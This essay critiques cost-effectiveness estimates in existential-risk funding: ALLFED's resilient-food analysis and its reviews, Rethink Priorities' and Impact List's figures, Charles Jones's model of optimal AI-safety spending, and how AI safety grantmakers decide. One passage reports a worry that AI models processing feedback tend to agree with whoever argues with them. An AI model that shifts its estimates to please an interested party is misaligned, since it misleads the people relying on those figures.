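ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Their answers supply the estimates of how much of the future a catastrophe would destroy and how much of that loss $100 million would prevent, which are the inputs that nobody can look up.

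An earlier version of the analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, used seven replies. The average loss from a nuclear war was then 17% instead of 42%, and Denkenberger's confidence about the hundred-millionth dollar was about 60% instead of 84%. One additional reply can't explain the higher average loss, because that reply would have to be 217%, and a loss can't exceed 100% of the future. The authors must have collected new answers or calculated the average differently. A reviewer should ask which, because the higher average multiplies the estimated benefit of preparing for nuclear war by about 2.5.

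ALLFED also stands to receive much of the money if donors accept the result. In a 2025 appeal for $800,000, Denkenberger warned that ALLFED would otherwise have to halve its budget, and described resilient foods as highly cost-effective at a time when funding was moving toward AI safety.

The authors say they expect ALLFED's people to overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the value of the remedy, and they point out that asking for the "percent mitigation" presupposes that there is some. They kept the insiders' answers anyway, arguing that a variety of sources balances out each person's bias. That works when people are biased in different directions, but the authors expect the insiders to err in the same direction, and insiders were at least half of the sample.

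ALLFED still has good reason to model its own value, since few other people know what a seaweed farm costs or how fast a factory could switch from fish feed to human food. But expertise in food production doesn't qualify anyone to estimate what fraction of humanity's future a war would destroy. An organization in this position could supply the cost and engineering estimates itself and have people with no stake in the answer supply the rest.

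### The Unjournal's evaluations

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* had already passed peer review at the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction* when The Unjournal chose it for its first evaluation. The Unjournal asks experts to assess research publicly and rate it numerically, instead of accepting or rejecting it. It published three reports and the authors' reply alongside the preprint. The evaluators were Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies how to elicit probabilities from experts; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist.

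| Rating out of 100 | Bates | Hanea | Janzwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Methods | 50 | 70 | not qualified |
| Logic and communication | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| Openness and replicability | 70 | 73 | not qualified |
| Relevance to global priorities | 90 | 85 | 80 |

The overall ratings average 62, but a donor should pay more attention to Bates's rating of 40, because Bates was the only evaluator who specialized in cost-effectiveness. Bates gave the lowest score in every category except relevance, and concluded that moving money from AI safety to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone would be premature.

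Much of Bates's report is about the use of AI safety as the benchmark. A mediocre food program would look excellent compared with a sufficiently poor AI program, and even a harmful one could look better if the AI program did more harm. Bates wanted food compared with doing nothing, partly because companies might develop resilient foods without charity. The paper says that in a 10% shortfall, ordinary food would become too expensive for the poor. If they could still afford resilient food, its producers would make large profits, so investors already have a reason to pay for the research. This objection matters most to the survey version, in which more than half of the benefit comes from shortfalls.

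The survey drew the harshest comments. Bates called it a major source of avoidable uncertainty and suggested rerunning the model without the answers from the authors and ALLFED's affiliates, which would leave at most four. Bates also described Sandberg's version as another survey with one respondent, who was also an author. Its agreement with the first version therefore adds little evidence.

The paper had tested the result by setting inputs to pessimistic values until AI safety came out ahead, which took three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. Bates liked the method but pointed out that "pessimistic" meant the bottom of the paper's own ranges. With eight answers, the bottom of the range is the lowest answer anyone happened to give. If even one range is too narrow, the test can make the result look more robust than it is.

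Bates also thought the cost was far too low. Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war, because the model appeared to include nothing for distributing the knowledge or the raw materials and to assume that supply chains would survive. Bates also objected to the lack of a discount rate, and believed that either problem could reverse the conclusion. Adding a discount rate seems less likely to reverse it, because both programs protect the same future, so valuing that future less reduces the benefit of both. By the paper's figures, resilient foods also save present-day lives more cheaply than AI safety does.

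Hanea noticed that the authors had tested only the model's inputs, not its structure, and asked for one table listing the source of every number. Janzwood worried that a policymaker who read "84%" would assume it came from trials or historical frequencies. He suggested adding a phrase such as "high confidence", but that might make things worse, since the reader would lose the number without learning that it came from a simulation.

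Janzwood was the reviewer least concerned about the authors' interests. He considered self-advocacy common and partly unavoidable, because people who know a subject well enough to analyze it usually have a stake in it, and he thought the authors' disclosure was sufficient. (He disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his dissertation committee.) Readers can learn from the disclosure that they should be careful, but a version without the insiders' answers could also have helped them see how much to adjust the 42%.

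The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, and that they had meant to show the merit of resilient foods, not to take money from AI safety. The paper goes a little further, suggesting that resilient foods should get more money than AI safety in the near term. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but didn't give a new figure. If the true cost is three times as high, the average dollar's advantage falls from 20x to about 7x in the survey version and from 10x to about 3x in Sandberg's. They added that their estimate of the chance of nuclear war was conservative because it left out conflicts involving China. They didn't respond to the suggestion of dropping the insiders' answers.

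### An outside estimate in 15 to 20 hours

The reply also gave the figure Bates had asked for, for resilient foods on their own. The authors put it at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future per dollar, "or 500 basis points per $billion", but these two values differ by a factor of four. The first works out to 2,000 basis points per $1 billion, or $5,000 per microprobability, and the second to $20,000 per microprobability. Both are plausible readings of the paper, because the middle of the published range is near $20,000 for the survey version and nearer $5,000 for Sandberg's.

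Marie Buhl reached a very different answer in Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, written in 2022 to help the organization decide whether to launch a project in this area. Buhl spent about 10 hours on a first draft and another 5 to 10 revising it after comments from ALLFED's staff, and warned readers that it was the work of a junior generalist with no background in natural science. The project was a series of pilots to show that producers could scale up resilient foods quickly. Buhl estimated:

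1. The pilots cost $10 million to $100 million, roughly in line with ALLFED's own figures.
2. Nuclear war carries a 0.18% existential risk this century.
3. The pilots have a 15% to 60% chance of getting governments or philanthropists to adopt strong plans.
4. Strong plans remove 5% to 30% of the risk from a nuclear winter.

Buhl described the third and fourth inputs as "just my intuition". Moving both from the bottom of their ranges to the top makes the pilots 24 times as valuable. The overall estimate was $260 million per basis point, or $2.6 million per microprobability, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per basis point.

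Using the middle of each range gives a price far below $260 million per basis point. The pilots would remove about 1.2 basis points for $55 million, or $47 million per basis point. The gap probably comes from a few simulated cases with almost no effect, as does NunoSempere's mean price of $93.8 billion. Buhl's software produced a different result on each run, sometimes a negative one, so Buhl took the median of 11 runs after discarding the negatives. Rethink Priorities had an ordinary funding bar of $500 million per basis point and a strict one of $100 million. The pilots pass the ordinary bar at either price, but they pass the strict one only at $47 million.

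Buhl gave the model limited weight and concluded that the pilots were probably worth doing, but by somebody with more expertise than Rethink Priorities. Buhl also explains why ALLFED's estimates are about 100 times more optimistic than Buhl's. The paper estimates that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 1% to 90% of the future's value, compared with Buhl's 0.12% to 2%. Buhl also ignored 10% shortfalls and expected preparation to prevent less of the damage.

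### How Impact List reused the number

In 2026 Buhl's estimate became the starting point for another one. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) presents a website that ranks 73 philanthropists by how many lives their donations have saved. The site's creator had classified ALLFED as disaster relief. Denkenberger objected that the charity also protects the long-term future and proposed using the site's figure for AI safety instead, because outside analyses had found ALLFED and AI safety about equally cost-effective, a much weaker claim than 400x.

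The creator had no time to analyze ALLFED and gave the job to two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, with minimal prompting. Their first version covered only this century. Denkenberger asked for a long-term estimate too and pointed out that the models had missed Buhl's post. The next version used the post but assumed that a donation to a resilient-food organization removes a third as much risk per dollar as Buhl's pilots, because Buhl had worked quickly and had modeled a hypothetical program instead of a marginal donation. That raised the cost to $7.8 million per microprobability. The site then assumed that strong work across the wider field of disaster preparedness is half as cost-effective as resilient-food donations, which doubled the cost to $15.6 million.

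| Estimate | Per basis point | Per microprobability |
|---|---|---|
| Food, Denkenberger and colleagues | $500,000 to $2 million | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Food pilots, Rethink Priorities | $260 million | $2.6 million |
| Food organization, Impact List | $780 million | $7.8 million |
| AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues (median) | $250 million | $2.5 million |
| AI safety, Impact List | $120 million | $1.2 million |

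By the paper's figures, resilient foods are at least 125 times cheaper than AI safety per microprobability of risk removed. With Buhl's price in place of the paper's, the two cost almost the same, and by Impact List's figures AI safety is more than six times cheaper. The $800,000 that ALLFED requested in 2025 would remove at least 40 microprobabilities at the paper's prices and about a tenth of one at Impact List's.

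Denkenberger was glad that the site now had any long-term figure for ALLFED, but thought the factor of three should have been applied in the opposite direction. ALLFED has received little money, so under the paper's assumption of logarithmic returns, its next dollar should do more good than the average dollar of a large program. It was also planning cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. Bates had questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns, arguing that if the money buys an invention, the first dollars achieve nothing until the whole invention is funded. The truth is probably in between, because a cheap experiment can be useful without a complete program, but neither side has data on this.

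His other objection was stronger. For this century, the AI models had relied on an outside study of policy advocacy and marked down ALLFED's pilots because nobody had evaluated them. For the long-term future, they relied on Buhl's study of pilots and marked down everything else, including policy, for the same reason. Denkenberger proposed treating ALLFED's activities as about equally cost-effective, since ALLFED tries to equalize their cost-effectiveness at the margin.

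The site justified its figure for the wider field by saying that resilient food was the only part with a quantitative independent estimate. That estimate was Buhl's, so the site's default value for donations to disaster preparedness now depends partly on two intuitions from a quick exercise. The two later factors add no evidence about food or nuclear war. Correcting Buhl's price to $47 million per basis point would mean dividing all three figures, $2.6 million, $7.8 million and $15.6 million, by more than five. A reader who saw them on three different pages might mistake them for a range of expert opinion.

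The site's creator considered letting AI models process such feedback automatically, but worried that people could exploit the models' tendency to agree with whoever is arguing. That worry is reasonable here because the most detailed feedback came from Denkenberger, ALLFED's co-founder. His corrections mostly favored ALLFED, which could reflect bias, his knowledge of what an outsider had overlooked, or both. His objection about unevaluated work is right regardless of his connection to the charity.

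### What the reviewers could and couldn't test

Informal criticism caught one important problem. A reader of the 2018 version noted that its upper bound for the chance of nuclear war, 7% a year, implied a war about every 14 years, although there had been none for some 75 years. The published paper accounts for the years without nuclear war since 1975, which lowers the survey version's average from about 2% a year to under 0.8%, and it credits the writer Zvi Mowshowitz with improving these probabilities. ALLFED also reports that a grant investigator objected to the way it had estimated a key parameter, which favored its case. ALLFED and the investigator revised the model together, with little effect on the conclusions.

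The forum reader had asked a few separate questions about the odds of war, climate change and future crop yields. The Unjournal's evaluators had to cover the whole argument, so they also raised the survey, the yardstick and the missing market, and the authors had to answer under their own names. The authors' admission that the cost was too low is the most useful part of the exchange for a donor. But none of the three evaluators mentioned the jump from 17% to 42%, and nobody ran the model without the insiders. Bates could check only the online copies of the model. The individual survey answers were in a second file, which needed specialist software that Bates couldn't get to work.

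Both the authors and Buhl discuss ways that preparation could do harm, but their calculations omit these, except for a small deduction for moral hazard in the paper. A reader of Buhl's post had built a model that includes one such harm, and estimated that preventing food shocks worldwide would improve humanity's prospects by 38 basis points, with a range from a loss of 74 to a gain of 201. The range includes losses because the reader assumed that the long-term future would be worse if countries with poor social and economic indicators emerged from the disaster with more influence. The reader was quite unsure of that assumption. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, which describes such a model, presents its output only as an improvement on the "direct guesses" in the paper and in Buhl's post.

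More research could replace some of those guesses. Pilots would show what resilient foods cost and how quickly producers can scale them up, and a new survey could recruit people with no connection to ALLFED. But pilots can't measure how much of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy, the input on which Buhl disagrees most with the paper.

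## How much governments should spend: the missing term

ALLFED, MATS and ControlAI raise money in the millions, but some economists think governments should be spending hundreds of billions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones found that, under most of the assumptions he tried, the US should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion, on preventing AI from killing everyone.

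Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), to avoid a 1% chance of dying. He also notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He uses this to show that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of this size, without claiming that 4% was the right amount. His baseline for AI is a 1% risk over ten years, well below the median of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a large survey. He gives no value to future generations.

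(Jones is now on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, but he wrote the paper before the move.)

### The model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't. With Jones's baseline values, the risk is:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

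Half of the 1% risk is therefore permanent, however much people spend. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. Jones expresses this as:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is about 180. Multiplying the lowest values Jones considers plausible gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The full model usually gives much more:

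| Assumption changed | Optimal share of GDP, per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
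| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

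### How much risk a dollar removes

Data or surveys exist for most of these inputs, such as the value of a life and experts' opinions of the risk, but not for effectiveness. For the simple formula, Jones writes that a value of at least 0.01 "seems plausible", and he cites no study. For the simulations, he assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, which amounts to saying that he doesn't know. He acknowledged the gap in August 2025, when he presented the argument on a slide that ended "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

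Nobody has yet measured how much danger safety research removes, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper instead calculates how productive that research would have to be for a particular policy to succeed. In one scenario, a regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and allows AI development to run at most 12 months late. Safety research then has to be at least 57% as productive as forecasters' judgments imply, or no policy can meet both limits. A funder could similarly calculate the lowest effectiveness that would justify a budget, then ask whether anyone has evidence that the research is that effective.

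Jones's published equation has such a threshold. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, and the other inputs stay at their baseline, optimal spending is zero. Above that threshold it rises steeply, to 1% of GDP at 15.6% and 7.2% of GDP at 20%. No evidence could distinguish 15% from 16%, yet that difference changes optimal US spending from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

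The threshold looks suspicious when expressed as a price per basis point of risk removed. If US GDP is $30 trillion a year, removing 15% of the removable risk means paying $30 trillion for 7.5 basis points, or $4 trillion each. Jones calculates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP, or $18 trillion, to remove all 50 removable basis points, which is only about $370 billion each. At his baseline, even the first dollar reduces risk at a price of $870 billion per basis point, so people should spend nothing. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to remove two thirds of a risk that people would pay only 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate.

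The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts income in ten-year periods but values the rest of a person's life at 180 times one *year's* consumption. The multiple would be 18 in matching units, so the published equation makes life ten times too valuable relative to income. Jones's introduction avoids this by spreading the willingness to pay over 10 or 20 years. With the units corrected, the baseline optimum falls from 15.8% to zero, and most of the simulations would give zero too.

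That doesn't mean governments should spend nothing, because Jones's baseline price is far higher than any benchmark from people who work on existential risk. Solving the equation at their prices gives:

| Price of a basis point at the first dollar | Optimal US spending per year, as published | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 trillion (a year's GDP removes 15%) | $0 | $0 |
| $870 billion (Jones's baseline, 50%) | $4.7 trillion | $0 |
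| $130 billion (top of Jones's range, 99%) | $2.1 trillion | $650 billion |
| $20 billion (Cotra) | $520 billion | $290 billion |
| $3 billion (NunoSempere, maximum) | $110 billion | $72 billion |
| $100 million (Linch) | $5.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $5.4 million (NunoSempere, minimum) | $360 million | $300 million |

Recommended spending is highest in the middle of the table, because safety isn't worth buying when it is too expensive, and when it is very cheap, a small budget removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. Someone who believes that AI safety research is extremely cost-effective therefore has less reason to want $300 billion a year for it, at least if the risk is 1%. If the risk is 10% and half of it is removable, all the budgets in the last column that depend on outside benchmarks rise about tenfold. At Linch's price, the US should then spend about $41 billion a year.

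### "Underfunded by more than three orders of magnitude"

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) presented Jones's result on an effective altruism forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post gives Jones's conclusion as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and compares this with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024. It concludes that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

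The arithmetic at the low end is right, but 8% of US GDP is about $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion, so the top of the range should be about 23,000 times. The 8% is also the average across Jones's simulations, not the top of his range, and the 1% is a level that about two thirds of them reach, not the bottom. A third of the simulations gave zero, which the post doesn't mention.

The $100 million comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who added up entries in grant databases, according to a New York Times column reprinted as DT Next's *Future-proofing*. His post, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, describes the total as probably conservative because it mainly covers the major AI safety funds. The total leaves out most academic grants and small donors, as well as work inside AI companies, which he separately put at $32 million a year. It may also undercount the big funders.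 Coefficient Giving says it alone committed $168 million in 2024, though that figure includes security and fieldbuilding.

The baseline is also out of date. Manifund expects funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and 1% of US GDP is about 170 times that. Repeating the 2025 multiplier today overstates the gap by a factor of nearly 20, even if Jones's 1% is correct.

The multiplier describes how long spending should continue, but a donor could also misread it as a measure of how good the next grant is. A donation isn't 3,000 times as good as other uses of the money just because safety is underfunded by a factor of 3,000. In Jones's published baseline, the first dollar of safety spending brings benefits worth about $4.20, and with matching units it brings about 42 cents.

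### Why the size of a loss can't set a budget

A commenter on ControlAI's request reached a similar conclusion much faster. The commenter put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% to 5%, multiplied it by world GDP of $111 trillion, and got an expected loss of $1.11 trillion to $5.55 trillion. The commenter argued that a rational, risk-neutral planner should therefore budget at least $1.1 trillion. Spending on existential risk was below $1 billion, so the commenter also found a gap of more than three orders of magnitude.

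The commenter's calculation has little in common with Jones's, so it provides little independent support for his result. The commenter's lower figure is 1% of GDP because the commenter assumed a 1% risk, while Jones's 1% is a level of spending that most of his simulations exceed. The commenter also valued everything a catastrophe would destroy at a single year's output, which is surely too low.

The bigger mistake is to treat an expected loss as a budget. Suppose a warehouse worth $1 million has a 5% chance of burning down, so the expected loss is $50,000. A $2,000 sprinkler system would cut the chance to 1%. That saves $40,000 on average, so the owner should buy it. A guard who costs $30,000 would then cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which saves only $5,000, so the owner shouldn't hire one. The right budget is $2,000. If the danger were an earthquake that no precaution could affect, the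 expected loss could still be $50,000, but the right budget would be zero.

An expected loss does set a ceiling on spending, since nobody should pay more to prevent a loss than it would cost on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a lower ceiling for information security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often far smaller. For the commenter's $1.11 trillion, the limit would be about $410 billion. The assumptions may not hold for AI, but Jones's risk formula has the same property if people value each dollar equally. This is another reason to doubt a baseline that costs more than the expected loss.

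*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also reports very high sums. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which people give up part of their consumption every year and AI is certain to bring prosperity. It concludes from this comparison, and from the small amounts now spent on safety, that underinvestment is "colossal". But the comparison assumes that the payment makes AI safe. It shows how much safety would be worth to people, but a finance ministry also needs to know whether spending can achieve it.

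### The case from standard government methods

The best reason to take these large sums seriously is that they come from methods governments already use. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that appeals to future generations justify too much. If the loss of all future people matters overwhelmingly, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what people would pay for their own safety, already justifies far more than governments spend now.

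Their example is a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate the benefit to the US as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
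3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package costs up to $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most inputs. With the values they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

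The first step is again the missing term, which is how much the package would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. To defend their figure, they ask readers to picture a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the probability easier to think about but adds no evidence for it. The package needs to reduce the risk by about six basis points to cover its cost. They assume ten and believe the true figure is closer to 50, but if the reduction is only one, the benefit is $65 billion, far less than the cost.

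The evidence on pandemics is better. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the US at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. The size of the cut is still a judgment, but the figures for how often pandemics strike and how much damage they do come from experience, and nothing comparable exists for AI takeover.

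Advocates who cite this chapter in support of enormous AI budgets should note that pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of its itemized total of $320 billion. AI safety and governance get "up to $10 billion" over the decade, or up to $1 billion a year. That is about ten times McAleese's figure for 2024, but less than private funders expect to give in 2026. A package can also pass as a whole even if some of its parts would fail. One reader raised this with Thornley, who agreed that a fuller analysis should address it but thought each part would plausibly pass on less cautious assumptions.

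### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's argument values a life at $10 million. The same money could save about 2,000 times as many lives, and with much more certainty. The reader still thought there were strong reasons to invest in AI safety, including the value of future generations and the difficulty of expanding the best health programs. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who count American lives and use standard values for them.

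That is a fair defense of Jones. The $10 million is what Americans would give up for their own safety, and a US agency that rejects a safety program won't normally send the money to a malaria charity, but a donor can. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If people everywhere count, it saves at least 5 million lives at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if it cuts the risk by 50 basis points. Even at $16,000, GiveWell's charities save a life for about a third as much, as long as they can use more money.

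How much governments should spend on AI safety depends on the price of risk reduction. Malaria charities save lives at $5,000 each, so with 8 billion people alive, a donor who gives no weight to future generations would break even at $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction. By Jones's figures, the US government could pay up to about $370 billion for the same basis point and still serve its own citizens.

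## How AI safety funders judge applications

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety rules, closed in 2025 after five major funders had turned it down. Its director then wrote that nobody had told him what results the funders expected for the Center's $2 million, such as how many bills it should help edit, how often the press should quote it or how many congressional officials it should meet. If he had known in 2023, he might have said that the budget was too small, and the donors could have kept their money.

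He also published two of the rejections. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record. It concluded that the Center's counterfactual impact fell short of an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups. The email included no estimate of that impact and no explanation of how high the bar was. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote that it knew of more promising projects in AI policy than its donors could fund.

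In this case, the applicant couldn't trace how the funders had reached their judgment, just as donors couldn't trace the probability ControlAI published to any calculation.

The director isn't neutral, since he lost his funding and believes advocacy deserves far more money than research. But he sent a draft to the five funders before publishing, and he says their corrections didn't change his main point that the funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. Other applicants had similar complaints. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, with 15 years of experience in advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks and also got a rejection without a detailed explanation.

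### The case for scoring rubrics

The director blames the lack of criteria partly on the funders' backgrounds. He read the online profiles of AI safety staff at the five funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. Profiles can be incomplete, and he asked readers to correct him. He also counted four research-minded people for every political advocate on these teams, and suspects the teams fund research because it is familiar to them.

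He argues that experience inside the movement doesn't make up for this, because it comes with so little feedback. Funders of malaria programs can see whether cases fall and learn which of their methods picked the best charities, but funders of AI governance may not find out whether their grants prevented a catastrophe until it is too late to make different ones.

He wants funders to use scoring rubrics, which assign a fixed number of points to each criterion and state what an applicant must do to earn them. He worked for five years at HomeBase, which ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. A program that moved people into apartments could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. When something was hard to count, the rubric divided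 it into smaller parts, and independent judges scored each part. HomeBase averaged the judges' scores and published the ranking, so every applicant could see who had won and why.

The director thinks a grantmaker who disagrees with the points total should be free to ignore it after writing down the reason. The exercise is meant to make funders decide in advance what they care about, and to make it harder to favor a project just because they like the people running it.

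He estimates that Open Philanthropy could pay for this with 5% of a typical foundation's overhead, or about $600,000 a year. A smaller donor could hire an analyst to write criteria and run one grant round for about $50,000. He suggests that this could start to make sense for someone giving away $100,000, if better choices do twice as much good. That donor would just break even, because the remaining $50,000 would do as much good as the original $100,000. A donor with $1 million would gain a lot, but only if the analyst doubled the value of the grants, and he offers no evidence for that.

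### What funders write down and what they publish

The funders do more analysis than their rejection letters show. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator who likes a project usually first writes a short case for senior colleagues. The investigation then typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Afterward, the investigator writes a longer case, and senior staff decide within a week or two. Over 99.5% of the grants they approve at this stage go ahead, so the internal write-up matters much more than the later formal steps.

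*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) describes what a funder's investigators include in their grant write-ups. They sometimes include a rough cost-effectiveness calculation, which for work on the long-term future focuses on how much the grant might lower the chance of a global catastrophe. They also present the best argument that the grant will achieve nothing and explain why it didn't persuade them. The funder encourages them to make predictions that someone can check later. It used to publish these predictions, but by 2019 it only tracked them internally and used them when deciding on renewals.

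Outsiders see little of how AI safety funders judge applications. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* states that it lists almost all of its grants, but Open Philanthropy stopped writing about each one in detail. It has also published six considerations for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, which it weighs "holistically". An applicant can't tell from these publications whether anyone estimated the project's impact, or whether the estimate affected the decision.

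Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a similar process. Longview's investigators ask early on how to think about a grant's cost-effectiveness and what would happen without the grant. At least two staff members must consider the opportunity exceptional. Donors then receive a report with quantitative predictions, the best case against the grant and a plan for monitoring it. A staff member told forum readers that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, although its method differs from GiveWell's. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that reports on Longview's private funds go only to donors so that the funds can support confidential projects.

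At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund financed an application if its average score cleared a threshold, which had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. The fund had no list of what earned a point, so each score reflected only a manager's opinion. When the Center's director asked one manager about written criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund had them. HomeBase shows that some public funders do, and several foundations also publish rubrics.

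The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside recommenders, who give applicants anonymous feedback and answer one round of follow-up questions. One recommender told the Center that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, despite working far more than the required hours. He had to rely heavily on rules of thumb, and he told anyone planning a large donation to do their own research.

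Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains its choices in public. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Main evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | After an earlier test, Google cut Gemini's compliance with some manipulative requests by over 50 percentage points |
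| Future Matters | $301,600 | It coordinates about 130 organizations, and others handed it two groups they couldn't sustain |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | The EU's AI Office needs tests for manipulation before its powers take effect |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | It has advised UK officials for years and has placed stories in major media |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A US government institute adopted its format for reporting test results |

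The evidence for FAR.AI is unusually good for this field because a company changed its product after a specific test. The post explains why each of the five grants might be useful, but it doesn't estimate how much risk any of them removes or compare them with projects that Founders Pledge turned down. A reader therefore can't tell whether $500,000 is better spent on FAR.AI or on someone else.

### Why funders don't publish more

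AI safety funders are short of grantmakers. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time staff in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. A broader definition gave him 70 to 90, and Manifund counted 140, perhaps because it included more kinds of staff. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. He had seen good proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Explaining every rejection would leave even less time for evaluation.

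He also argued that grantmakers do more than sort applications. They look for gaps in the field and persuade people to start organizations that fill them. A published rubric is less useful for this work because nobody has applied yet. It could also penalize new projects. When Open Philanthropy first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, the program was a side project run by students, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. A rubric with many points for track record would probably have ranked it near the bottom. But MATS is an example chosen because it succeeded, and a fair test would also count the small grants from 2019 that came to nothing.

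Estimates also go out of date quickly. Funders set their bar according to how much money they expect to have, and in this field that changes within months. The first question in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that many of the field's donors are heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could leave much less to give away, and funders would have to raise their bar. One commenter thought the chance might be above 10%. Chen wrote the questions in October, and by late November he was warning readers that some things had changed, such as Anthropic's stock market listing.

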